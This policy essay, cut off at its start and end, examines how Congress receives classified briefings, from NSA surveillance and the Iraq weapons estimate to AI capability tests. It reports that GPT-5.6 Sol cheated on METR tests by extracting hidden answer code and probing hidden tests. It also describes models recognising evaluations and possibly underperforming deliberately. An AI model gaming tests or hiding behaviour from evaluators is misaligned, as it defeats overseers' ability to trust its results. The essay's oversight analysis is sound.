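Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have complained to the president, pressed his party's leader or tried to cut the funding. Congressional Research Service analysts later noted that no statute clearly barred him from telling the rest of the committee. But the officials who briefed him had forbidden him to tell them, and a member who ignored such an order risked being accused of leaking and might be told less in later briefings. He also couldn't cut the funding without his colleagues' votes.

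The letter was useful mainly as a record. After the disclosure, the administration argued that the programme had Congress's full support. Hayden told the inspectors general that in the many briefings he gave, no member ever suggested that the NSA should stop. That may be true, but Rockefeller's copy of the letter showed that at least one member had not endorsed the programme and had explained why he couldn't.

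A similar problem arose in March 2004, when officials briefed the Gang of Eight after the acting attorney general refused to certify that part of the programme was legal. According to a draft NSA report later leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor, Hayden decided the next day to continue the programme, partly because the members he had briefed supported it. No official account of what the members said is public. Officials can thus cite a briefing as approval, and members have little evidence to dispute this if nobody wrote down what they said.

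### What changed after the disclosure

The inspectors general counted about 49 briefings on the programme for members of Congress and their staff between October 2001 and January 2007. Seventeen took place before the press disclosed the programme in December 2005, or about one every three months. Afterwards there were more than two a month. The count is a poor measure of how well Congress understood the programme, because it leaves out what was said and a single member could attend many sessions.

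More briefings did not immediately give members better information. Rockefeller began asking in February 2006 for the presidential orders, the legal opinions and evidence that the programme worked. By September he had received only a fax of approved talking points. The committee got the orders and opinions on 9 October 2007, when the administration wanted a new surveillance law that would also protect phone and internet companies from lawsuits over their help. Nine days later the committee approved a bill by 13 votes to 2. The administration probably handed over the documents because it needed the committee's votes.

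The executive branch had also let too few experts check those opinions. Until 2003 only one lawyer in the office that gives the government its legal advice, John Yoo, knew about the programme, and his supervisor did not. His successors later found serious factual and legal flaws in his work, and some of his memos did not accurately describe what the NSA was doing. The DOJ OIG concluded that the tight limits on who could know had kept the department from reviewing the programme's legality properly. A legislator who asked in 2002 whether the Justice Department had approved the programme could have received a truthful yes without learning how few experts had checked its legality.

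### Restricted briefings without a legal basis

The Gang of Eight exception covers only covert action, and the surveillance programme was almost certainly intelligence collection. In a January 2006 memo, *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed*, Cumming, a Congressional Research Service specialist, found that limiting the briefings to a few leaders appeared to be inconsistent with the law, which entitles the full committees to the information.

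The administration could answer that the law also requires "due regard" for sources and methods, and that committee leaders had long accepted restricted briefings. Cumming answered the first argument by saying that Congress had accepted that officials might hold back "certain sensitive aspects" of a programme in very rare cases, but not explicitly that they could hide the programme's existence from the committees.

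Both committees' rules give every member access to all papers the committee receives. Officials can largely avoid those rules by briefing the leaders orally, which leaves no papers. *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (Rollins and Lange, 2012) reports that Silvestre Reyes, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, said he couldn't bring a lawyer or a subject expert to such briefings during the Bush administration. He said this put the committee at "a huge disadvantage".

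Committee leaders have sometimes chosen to share restricted information with their full committee. In the late 1970s Birch Bayh, the Senate committee's chairman, and Barry Goldwater, its vice chairman, kept some matters to themselves and took others to the full committee. Before he became CIA director, Leon Panetta promised that if he restricted a briefing, he would discuss with the leaders when to inform the full committees. This arrangement is sensible, but it depends on the people involved. The 2010 rule requires that committee members at least be told that a restricted notice exists, but it applies only to covert action.

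This custom could easily extend to AI. As far as is publicly known, the NSA director briefed only the Senate committee's chairman and vice chairman on Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026. If the briefing was oral, their colleagues would have no document to ask for.

### How the House and Senate learned about telephone records

In 2006 the secret court began approving bulk collection of telephone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records "relevant" to an investigation. The section had an expiry date, so every member of Congress had to vote on renewing it, including hundreds who didn't know how the government was using it.

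At Reyes's request, the Justice Department prepared a classified description of the programme for members of Congress. The Justice Department (2009) wrote to him on 14 December 2009 that it agreed all members should have access. The description explained that the court's orders covered substantially all the calls the companies handled, including calls within the United States, so a member who read it would have understood the programme's scale.

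But few members had much time to read it. The leaders of the Senate committee invited their colleagues to see the document on 23 February 2010, ten weeks after the department had sent it, and Reyes invited House members the next day. The Senate extended the law by voice vote on the 24th, and the House followed on the 25th. House members therefore had about a day to read the document in a secure room and reconsider their votes, without aides from their own offices.

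On 2 February 2011, Assistant Attorney General Weich sent an updated version of the document to the House committee's new chairman, Mike Rogers, and its senior Democrat (Weich, 2011). The Senate committee again invited all senators to read it. But the House committee's leaders withheld it from other representatives in the months before a key vote, according to *House panel withheld document on NSA surveillance program from members* (2013), a press report reposted by Equipo Nizkor. Representatives first elected in 2010 had not been in Congress for the earlier version, and International Business Times' *NSA FISA Metadata Program* reports that many of them voted on the renewal without having seen any version.

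Rogers replied that he had held classified briefings before the votes and invited every member. emptywheel's *Mike Rogers Says 4 Briefings Recently Makes Up for Withholding Information* (2013), a post on a national security blog, reproduces his statement. Another post there, emptywheel's *Mike Rogers' Double Secret Invitation to Dance* (2013), recounts his complaint that "very few members" accepted his invitations to regular counterterrorism briefings and that some had skipped sessions on the NSA's bulk surveillance.

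Low attendance is a fair complaint, and it would probably affect briefings on AI tests too. But an unclassified invitation couldn't explain what made the session unusual, so busy members had little reason to attend. A briefing also doesn't replace a document, because members forget what they hear and nobody can later check an oral explanation against a text. No public record shows how many members read the 2010 document or the 2011 one, so it is hard to know how much difference the House committee's decision made.

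### Did it matter that members didn't know?

In August 2013, an executive branch white paper used the documents to argue that Congress had been on notice of the collection and had consented to the government's reading of the statute by renewing the law without changing it. Techdirt's *White House Knew That Mike Rogers Withheld Details Of NSA Surveillance* pointed out a gap in this argument, because the white paper credited both committees with sharing the 2009 document but mentioned only the Senate committee for the 2011 version.

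A federal appeals court held in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015) that Section 215 did not authorise the bulk programme, and that Congress could not have approved an interpretation that many of its members, and the whole public, didn't know about. Agencies therefore have a selfish reason to inform the full chambers properly, since a vote by uninformed members may not protect a programme in court.

It is less clear that better-informed members would have voted differently. The 15 members of the Senate Intelligence Committee had access to the details in May 2011, and only two, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, voted against renewal. The full Senate renewed the law 72 to 23, so committee members were, if anything, more supportive than senators who knew less.

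Public disclosure had a much larger effect. Snowden's documents appeared in June 2013, three months after the Director of National Intelligence had denied in open testimony that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. In July the House, which had comfortably renewed the law two years earlier, came within 12 votes of defunding the bulk programme. A reform bill failed in the Senate in 2014, but the USA Freedom Act passed in June 2015. It ended the NSA's bulk collection and left the records with phone companies, which had to search them for specific terms under a court order. It also required officials to review the secret court's important opinions for public release, much as Rockefeller and Wyden had requested in 2008.

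Members may have first learned the facts in 2013, or they may have heard from angry voters. Both probably contributed. If pressure from voters mattered more, wider classified briefings on AI would inform legislators but might not change many votes.

In *Congressional Oversight of National Security Activities* (2008), law professor Heidi Kitrosser describes the sharing of secrets with Congress as an "information funnel", in which the executive branch first informs a small group of legislators, who can then judge whether more of their colleagues, or the public, need to know. This limits the early risk of leaks without giving the president the final say over who learns what. But it works only if the first group can understand the information and is free to pass it on. In 2003 the executive branch blocked the next stage. In 2011 the Justice Department was willing to inform the whole House, but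 the House's own committee leaders blocked the disclosure, a failure that a law aimed only at agencies would not have addressed.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once had a committee with strong rights to secret technical information and the staff to use it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian commission to run the nuclear programme and a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee it. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". A 1954 law put the same duty on the Defense Department for its atomic work and required other agencies to supply information on request. The committee could hire its own experts and borrow specialists from the agencies. It also wrote the legislation in its field, which joint committees normally can't do.

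Congress later copied the phrase "fully and currently informed" into intelligence law because it thought the duty had worked. The duty required officials to volunteer information instead of waiting for the right question. According to Cumming, the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote in 1980 that the joint committee had received complete and timely notice of the government's atomic policies under this duty for over thirty years.

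A 1960 trip suggests how expertise helped the joint committee. Members visited NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. At one base they found a single American soldier with a rifle guarding allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs. The committee told President Kennedy that US control over the weapons was too weak, and Agnew helped promote electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming a bomb without a code. In 1962 Kennedy ordered such locks for the weapons in NATO's stockpile. A delegation without such expertise might well have noticed the lone guard, but it would have been less likely to know that a lock was feasible.

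The committee also promoted the technology it oversaw. Its chairman Brien McMahon campaigned for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and 1950, and later members pushed for nuclear submarines and power stations, sometimes harder than the commission wanted. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal argued that the committee had become so involved in making atomic policy that it was no longer separate from the executive branch. By the early 1970s, critics were accusing the committee and the commission of neglecting reactor safety. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and abolished the committee in 1977.

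The charge is not entirely fair. In 1957 the committee held long public hearings on radioactive fallout, which gave the public much more information than the commission had volunteered. But the committee's strengths and its bias had the same causes. Members who served for decades knew the subject well, and many had chosen it because they believed in it. Their power over legislation gave officials good reason to keep them informed, but also made them partly responsible for the programme's success.

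The intelligence committees have often lacked expertise, and Amy Zegart, a political scientist, argues in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that Congress itself is responsible. She writes that intelligence work wins few votes at home, limits on service have pushed members out as they were learning the subject, and other committees control much of the money. In 2001, for example, an eight-year limit had removed so many people from the Senate committee that Bob Graham was the only Democrat left from the previous Congress, according to Adler and colleagues. When Roberts and Rockefeller took over the committee in 2003, each had served on it for two years. The Senate abolished the limit in 2004.

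### Getting expertise into the room

For AI, the cheapest improvement would probably be more technical staff with security clearances. If each party had one specialist on each of the two intelligence committees, the two armed services committees, Senate Commerce and House Science, there would be 12 in total, few enough for an agency to brief even on a compartmented test. They would know to ask how many attempts a model had and whether testers had removed its safeguards.

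The main difficulties with hiring specialists are that AI companies can pay much more than Congress, clearances can take months, and a specialist who hopes to return to a company may go easy on it. Each party also needs to choose its own staff. When three Senate staff gained access to the surveillance programme in 2006, the minority's counsel was not among them. The Senate made two changes in 2004 that offer a partial model. It again let each member of its intelligence committee designate a committee staffer, and it reserved for the minority at least 40% of the money divided between the chair and vice chair. Specialists could also come from a technical office that serves the whole legislature, which would spread the expense.

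A read-in admits someone to a compartmented programme. The person usually gets approval, receives a briefing and signs a nondisclosure agreement. A one-time read-in covers a single session or subject. It could let a member of the Senate Commerce Committee hear the NSA's finding on a model that an agency her committee oversees had also tested.

Congress already uses this approach for space programmes. In its August 2026 report on S. 4615, the Senate Intelligence Committee praises the defense committees for endorsing one-time read-ins to some military programmes. These read-ins helped the Intelligence Committee understand how the Defense Department protects intelligence satellites. The committee is still worried about barriers between military and intelligence special access programmes, so it plans to continue a yearly briefing with the heads of the spy satellite agency and the Space Force.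 The briefing is held at the highest classification level, with all relevant compartmented information available. A similar briefing on AI could bring together the NSA, CAISI and the committees that oversee them.

The same report recommends faster clearances or one-time read-ins for leading AI vendors and researchers, so they can help counter foreign threats. It would be odd to give a company's engineers access to such classified information but refuse it to a legislator's technical adviser.

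One-time read-ins go out of date quickly because AI capabilities can change a great deal within months. A member who has seen one part of the programme may also believe she knows all of it. Committees guard their jurisdiction, so the one that already has access may be reluctant to share it.

A joint committee on AI would go furthest. It could give one group of members a right to see test results from every agency, which would help because responsibility is now divided among the NSA, CAISI and the military. But atomic energy was a government monopoly when Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whereas private companies develop frontier models. Almost every existing committee also has some claim on AI. Members from states with AI companies or large data centres would be keen to join, much as supporters of atomic power once were.

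Congress could reduce that bias by denying the joint committee any power over AI spending and promotion. But agencies would then have less reason to cooperate with it, since much of the atomic energy committee's influence came from writing the laws. As a compromise, Congress could give the committee a legal right to information, limit its power to the testing rules, and rotate some of its seats. The committee would lose some expertise through rotation, which makes permanent staff more important.

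### Getting information out of the room

Notes would help members remember what officials told them and compare it with later events. A member could write classified notes and leave them in the committee's safe, while the committee and the agency each kept a copy of the slides and a list of who attended. For an AI briefing, the notes should include at least the model's version, its score and the threshold, since all three may change within months.

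Each copy can also be lost. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost an extract about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train to Washington, and nobody ever found it. The extract came from a history written by the atomic energy committee's own staff. Keeping notes in a secure room avoids most of this danger, but members still face limits on using them. Under rules that the House Intelligence Committee adopted in 2011, even the executive branch's records of the committee's closed sessions count as committee documents, and nobody may discuss them publicly without the committee's permission. That protects members from selective leaks by an agency, but a member who thinks an official has misrepresented a briefing also needs the committee's consent to prove it publicly.

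An unclassified summary would reach all 535 senators and representatives, as well as aides without clearances. For the NSA's AI tests, it could report how many models were tested, how many crossed the threshold, and whether officials had changed the threshold or the testers had disagreed. It would leave out the test questions and any details of how to carry out an attack. In their 2008 letter, Rockefeller and Wyden similarly asked for the court's important legal rulings with the sensitive facts removed. They warned that even many policymakers didn't understand how the courts were reading surveillance law.

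Agencies may respond with summaries too vague to inform anyone, and even an accurate summary can falsely reassure readers by leaving out the worst result. Even a bare count could move a company's share price if readers guessed which model was involved. Cleared staff from both parties could check each summary against the classified version before publication, which would catch some of these problems but delay release.

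The Senate has its own procedure for releasing classified information when the executive branch refuses to. Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which created the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1976, lets the committee vote to disclose information it holds if it judges that disclosure would serve the public interest. The president then has five days to object personally in writing and certify that the danger outweighs the public interest. If he does, the committee can't publish on its own, but the question can go to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and makes the final decision.

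The Senate has never used this procedure to publish information over a president's objection. The House has a similar rule, which its intelligence committee used in 2018 to release a memo on FBI surveillance, with the president's agreement. If senators did override an objection, they could expose a source by mistake, the agency might share less afterwards, and companies might stop giving the government unreleased models. The committee's majority can also prevent a vote. Still, an agency that knows the Senate could publish has some reason to negotiate over a summary.

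The resolution also lets the committee share classified information with other committees or individual senators if it keeps a written record of who received what. Under these rules, any senator can already read the classified annex to S. 4615. The committee could share AI test results the same way and send every office a short notice when new results arrived. This would take little effort and be less risky than publication, though senators would still have to make time to go and read the results.

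## What a briefing on an AI test must state

Even legislators who make time for a secret document often read only its summary. In the ten days before the Senate voted to authorise war with Iraq in October 2002, any senator could read a classified 92-page report on Iraq's weapons. Most apparently didn't, and relied on briefings and summaries. The full report overstated the evidence, and the summaries made its findings sound more certain still.

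### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgement on a security question. Senators on the intelligence committee asked for one on Iraq in September 2002, and officials finished it in about three weeks instead of the usual several months. Its summary, the "key judgments", stated without qualification that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of either.

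The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence then spent a year comparing the estimate with the intelligence behind it. Its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concluded that most of the major key judgements either overstated that intelligence or were not supported by it. The committee found no evidence that political pressure was the cause.

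The analysts knew that Iraq had made such weapons before 1991 and had lied to United Nations inspectors about them. They thought Iraq had kept some, but they didn't know. The committee considered that assessment reasonable but objected that the analysts had presented it as fact.

The main text of the estimate sometimes included qualifications that its summary left out. A CIA biological weapons analyst told the committee's staff that the summary's sentence about Baghdad's weapons lacked a caveat that appeared in the main text. A State Department analyst said that with more time the key judgements could have better reflected "what was in the back of the book". This worried him because many readers never get that far.

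A public white paper released the same month omitted further qualifications. Officials had begun it separately in May but adapted its key judgements from the classified ones.

| Subject | Classified key judgements | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 tonnes | Probably a few hundred tonnes |
| Biological weapons | "We judge that" Iraq has some agents | Iraq has some agents, which it could use "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |
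| Small drones | Probably for biological attack, but the Air Force thinks reconnaissance more likely | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological attack |
| Aluminium tubes | Most analysts think they are for enriching uranium, but the Energy Department disagrees | Most specialists think so, but "some" disagree |

The drafters left out the names of agencies that disagreed because, if Iraq had learned that an American agency thought the tubes were for rockets, it would have known that this was a believable cover story. That is a fair reason to leave the names out of a public paper, but it doesn't explain why the drafters cut "we judge", and it wouldn't justify hiding a dissent in a classified briefing.

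A briefing must name the agencies on each side, because a count alone can mislead. The "most agencies" that thought the tubes were for uranium included two that collect intelligence but don't do this kind of analysis. The four that do were evenly split, and the doubters included the Energy Department, which had the government's nuclear experts. On the drones, the dissenting Air Force office had primary responsibility for the subject.

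Nobody knows how many senators read the full estimate, and the committee said no record existed. In a later survey, 22 said they had read it, according to The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*. *The Washington Post* had earlier put the number at six, and a former committee aide was certain it was below ten. Senator John Kerry, who read only the summary, said he had got the information "straight" from senior officials.

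The full text influenced some readers. Bob Graham, the committee's chairman, voted against the war and cited the dissents, according to PolitiFact. But his Republican colleague Pat Roberts also read the full text and concluded that Iraq had the weapons. The body of the estimate had many of the same flaws as its summary, which limited how much careful reading could help. More time to write the estimate wouldn't have fixed its main flaws either, because the committee found that haste caused only minor inaccuracies.

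Some officials then went further than the estimate. In a later inquiry, the committee found that some of the administration's inaccurate public statements did not come from the agencies' judgements, according to Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*.

### How qualifications disappear

Qualifications can disappear without anyone intending to deceive. Each person who shortens a document cuts the words that seem least important, often a "probably", a footnote or a condition of the test. If four people in a row each keep 70% of the qualifications, only about 24% reach the last reader. These cuts tend to make claims stronger, because a claim still makes sense without its caveat.

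The results of a government AI test can be restated at least four times. Testers turn their logs into a technical report, an agency summarises it, an official presents the summary to a committee, and a member repeats the main point to colleagues.

In June 2026, Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, told a House cybersecurity subcommittee that a version of GPT-5.5 had "recently solved" a complex hacking simulation built by UK AISI (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). That was true, but UK AISI had reported a success rate of 3 in 10, on an undefended simulated network.

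Meserole also testified that the newest models' hacking abilities followed a long-standing trend. A month earlier, UK AISI had reported that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos substantially exceeded its own trends. Both accounts could be right, because Meserole was relying on other measures, including a programming benchmark on which Mythos scored only slightly above an earlier forecast. But a member who had only his testimony wouldn't have known that government testers had reported a different result.

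A briefing can also include too many qualifications. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* reports that after the 2004 inquiry, the CIA's John McLaughlin said the agency would avoid firm conclusions in key reports and give summaries tempered by doubts. An agency that hedges every claim avoids being wrong but tells legislators little. A sensible rule is to keep the qualifications that would change a reasonable listener's conclusion and drop the rest.

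### Reporting standards for AI tests

Researchers and governments have begun to list what a report on an AI test should contain. One of the most detailed lists comes from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Under the standard, a good report:

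- explains the threat, and which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out;
- describes the questions and how testers graded the answers;
- identifies the exact model, the safeguards that were on and the elicitation methods;
- gives the number of runs and the uncertainty, as well as typical and best scores;
- compares the model with people, or explains why that wouldn't make sense;
- sets out the conclusion, what evidence would overturn it and any notable disagreements.

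McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard for developers' public reports, but they expect it to extend easily to hacking and other subjects. The standard covers only how well testers report their work, so a poor test could still meet it. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, they recommend that the developer show it to an independent body, which then publicly confirms having seen it. Similarly, in a classified briefing, an agency that won't show a committee its test questions could name a cleared outside expert who has read them.

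Governments' own guidance is less complete. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of testing bodies whose ten members include the US and the UK, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends that testers decide beforehand what they are measuring, acknowledge what they have excluded, and record every change they make to prompts while trying to raise a score. But it mainly covers tests that software can grade, and it excludes tests of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) and the interpretation of results. It therefore offers limited help with the hacking tests that matter most to the NSA, and no help with explaining them to a committee.

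CAISI sought comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft guide to benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warned that common ways of reporting benchmarks can hide assumptions, confuse different kinds of performance and misstate the uncertainty. This guidance is voluntary, so a committee that wants these details has to request them or require them by law.

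### The model, the safeguards and the threshold

A briefing should give the developer's exact label for the version tested and the date of the test, because different versions of a model can share a name. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, traced a disagreement about Claude Mythos Preview to two versions with the same name. Some people had tested an early internal version, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and others had tested a much stronger one. Epoch calls the stronger one the "April" version, but the results UK AISI published in April apparently came from the weaker one.

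A briefing should also state which safeguards were on during the test. A score with safeguards shows roughly what an ordinary user could get from the model, while a score without them is closer to what a skilled jailbreaker or someone who stole the model could get. McCaslin and colleagues criticise developers that publish only the scores with safeguards. For tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave the research nonprofit METR (2026) both the final version and a "railfree" one, which presumably had fewer restrictions.

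A briefing that compares a model with people must state who those people were and whether their results were measured or estimated. An official who reports that a model beat "the average human" might mean members of the public or PhD chemists. In one of its hacking test suites, UK AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks.

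A briefing that mentions a threshold must tell members who set it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the company's new models as "High" capability in cybersecurity under OpenAI's own framework. The NSA's director decides on a different, classified threshold. An official who says a model "crossed the threshold" could mean either. The briefing should also state whether testers chose the threshold before they saw the results, since they can easily set one just above a score they already know.

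### Three successes in ten attempts

UK AISI's hacking simulation imitates a company's network. A model that already has access must complete 32 steps to take the network over, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

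Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. For 3 successes in 10, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range of plausible true rates, runs from about 11% to 60%. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos later finished in 6 of 10 attempts, for which the interval is about 31% to 83%.

The two intervals overlap so much that these attempts alone don't prove the newer version is better. If both versions had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before, which gave UK AISI other evidence of improvement.

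Narrowing the first interval to about ten percentage points either way would take roughly 80 attempts. That would be expensive, because each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

An attacker with an 11% chance of success per attempt would probably succeed at least once in ten tries, though on a real network someone might notice the failures. The simulation had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but that it couldn't say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

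### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports two scores for the model. It got 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another.

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the same maximum effort, the model scores 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other, so nearly all of the gap comes from the harness. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

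The number a legislator needs depends on her question. The standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies because it tests every model under the same conditions. The higher score is more useful if she wants to know what the model can do with good tools. Anyone assessing a danger should usually look at it too, since a capable attacker would use the best tools available.

When OpenAI announced Astra's 99.9% score, news coverage quickly and wrongly compared it with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this comparison itself. On the standard harness, Astra scored about 8 times as much as Sol, not nearly 13 times. Sol would also have scored higher with different settings. In July, OpenAI had published *How enabling two settings tripled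 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes how Sol improved after engineers let it keep its reasoning and condense long conversations.

Astra, with OpenAI's features, needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize compared it with about 500 members of the public who had not been chosen for their skill at puzzles, and for each level counted only those who finished it. ARC Prize does not claim that the result proves human-level intelligence in general.

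### A result that depended on cheating

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the length of software tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, which it calls the model's time horizon. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check.

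When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave about 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five working years). METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Each way of scoring measures something slightly different. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, so it makes sense to count that as a failure if an agency wants to use the model for legitimate programming. But finding a hole in the test environment also takes skill, and an official worried about hacking would want to know that the model found one. A briefing that gave only the 11.3-hour figure would omit this finding, which is perhaps the most interesting thing the testers saw.

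METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it relied instead on the long-term trend and on test scores that OpenAI had shared with it. A briefing should tell legislators that part of this evidence came from the developer.

A briefing should also state who could have changed the report. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on private information. METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

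### Misleading and accurate sentences

Each of the misleading sentences below has some basis in a published result.

| Test | Misleading sentence | Accurate sentence |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's network attack | Mythos can take over a company's network without human help. | An early version of Mythos took over a simulated, undefended network in 3 of 10 attempts after testers gave it access. A newer version did so in 6 of 10, but ten attempts give only a rough success rate. |
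| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra has improved from its predecessor's 7.8% to 99.9%. | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the conditions that gave its predecessor 7.8%, and 99.9% with extra memory features designed by OpenAI. |
| METR's time horizon | Independent testers found that GPT-5.6 Sol can do 270 hours of expert work. | METR could not measure the model reliably because it cheated. The estimates ran from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the cheating. |

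The accurate sentences are much longer, so someone is likely to shorten them. To prevent this, the testers could write them themselves, and the agency could promise to quote them in full.

### When a model recognises the test

Some models can detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This makes test results harder to trust because a model might behave differently when it doesn't detect a test. For example, during a test it could follow its rules more carefully or deliberately do badly on a dangerous task.

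METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name, despite measures to prevent this. The agent also inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

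Both cases weaken the common reassurance that testers saw no dangerous behaviour, though neither proves that a model changed its behaviour to mislead anyone. METR found it somewhat encouraging that Sol's bad behaviour was obvious enough to detect. If a later model appeared much better behaved, METR would worry that it had learned to hide bad behaviour. METR also warned that ordinary pre-release tests can't settle whether a model is doing this, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

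A briefing should therefore explain how the testers looked for signs of awareness. They might have read the model's written reasoning, as METR could, or compared its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. A finding of no signs is much weaker if they read only the final answers. If they didn't look, the briefing should state that.

### What a live demonstration can show

A successful demonstration, such as Anthropic's session on Mythos for House members, shows that a model can do the task, but not how often it fails. Mythos completed three of its ten attempted network attacks, and a recording of one of those three would leave a very different impression from a recording of one of the other seven.

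The audience also can't see how much the computing and specialists' time cost, or what access the model received beforehand. An attack that costs $50 to run is within reach of ordinary criminals, while one that costs $500,000 is mostly a threat from governments. A failed demonstration is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. When the first version of Mythos failed UK AISI's simulation of an industrial plant, the testers pointed out that it had got stuck in the office network and didn't conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

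A committee can learn more from a demonstration by having its own staff pick the task from a list that morning and by asking for several runs. A model with a 50% success rate would succeed five times in a row only about 3% of the time. The presenter should also provide a record of every rehearsal, including the failures and the total cost.

### A one-page briefing and questions to ask

The template below fits on a page. The last column fills it in from UK AISI's April post on Mythos, as an example.

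| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | One sentence that separates what testers saw from what they infer | Seen: took over a simulated network. Inferred: could attack small, weakly defended networks |
| Model | Exact version, test date and safeguards | Claude Mythos Preview, early version; safeguards not stated |
| Task | What the model had to do, and how this differed from real life | 32-step attack from inside a network, with no defenders |
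| Elicitation | Tools, computing budget and retries | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt; more would probably help |
| Result | Successes, attempts and uncertainty | 3 of 10; about 11% to 60% |
| Human comparison | Who the people were and how testers measured them | An estimated 20 hours of human work |
| Threshold | Where it is, who set it and when, and how close the model came | None stated |
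| Test problems | Cheating or awareness of the test, and how testers checked | Not stated |
| Not tested | The most important gaps | Defended networks; industrial equipment inconclusive |
| Disagreement | Who disagrees, what they think and their expertise | Not stated |
| Expiry | When the finding is likely to be out of date | Newer version finished 6 of 10 a month later |

The gaps in the last column give a member a list of what to ask about. They don't mean that UK AISI failed to check these things, because the source is a public post, not a classified briefing. Officials should keep every item on the page and mark any they can't fill in as "not tested", "not known" or "withheld". For withheld items, they should name someone outside the agency who has seen the details.

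Officials could still fill in the page with standard phrases, and a member with no technical adviser may not notice. These questions are harder to answer that way:

- What in the full report would most surprise someone who had read only this page?
- How many attempts did you make in total, including any you threw out?
- If you had scored the doubtful attempts the other way, what would the result be?
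- What could an attacker with more time, money or better tools have got from this model?
- What result would have led you to the opposite conclusion, and did you write that down before the test?
- Has the threshold changed since the last briefing, and would the previous model have crossed the new one?
- Who knows this subject best, do they agree with you, and when can we hear from them?
- Did the company or any other office change this page before we received it?
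- Has anyone independent repeated the test?

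## Checking briefings against the files: the CIA interrogation programme

A briefing can answer all of these questions and still be wrong, and members can rarely tell just by listening to it. Someone has to compare it with the agency's own records. The fullest public comparison is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (Senate Report 113-288, 2014).

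Between 2002 and 2008 the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad and used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on at least 39 of them. The techniques included slaps, sleep deprivation for up to 180 hours, and waterboarding, which simulates drowning. CIA officials told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the programme was professional, safe and necessary to save lives. After reading the CIA's files, the committee concluded that much of what the officials had told it was inaccurate.

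### How staff checked the briefings

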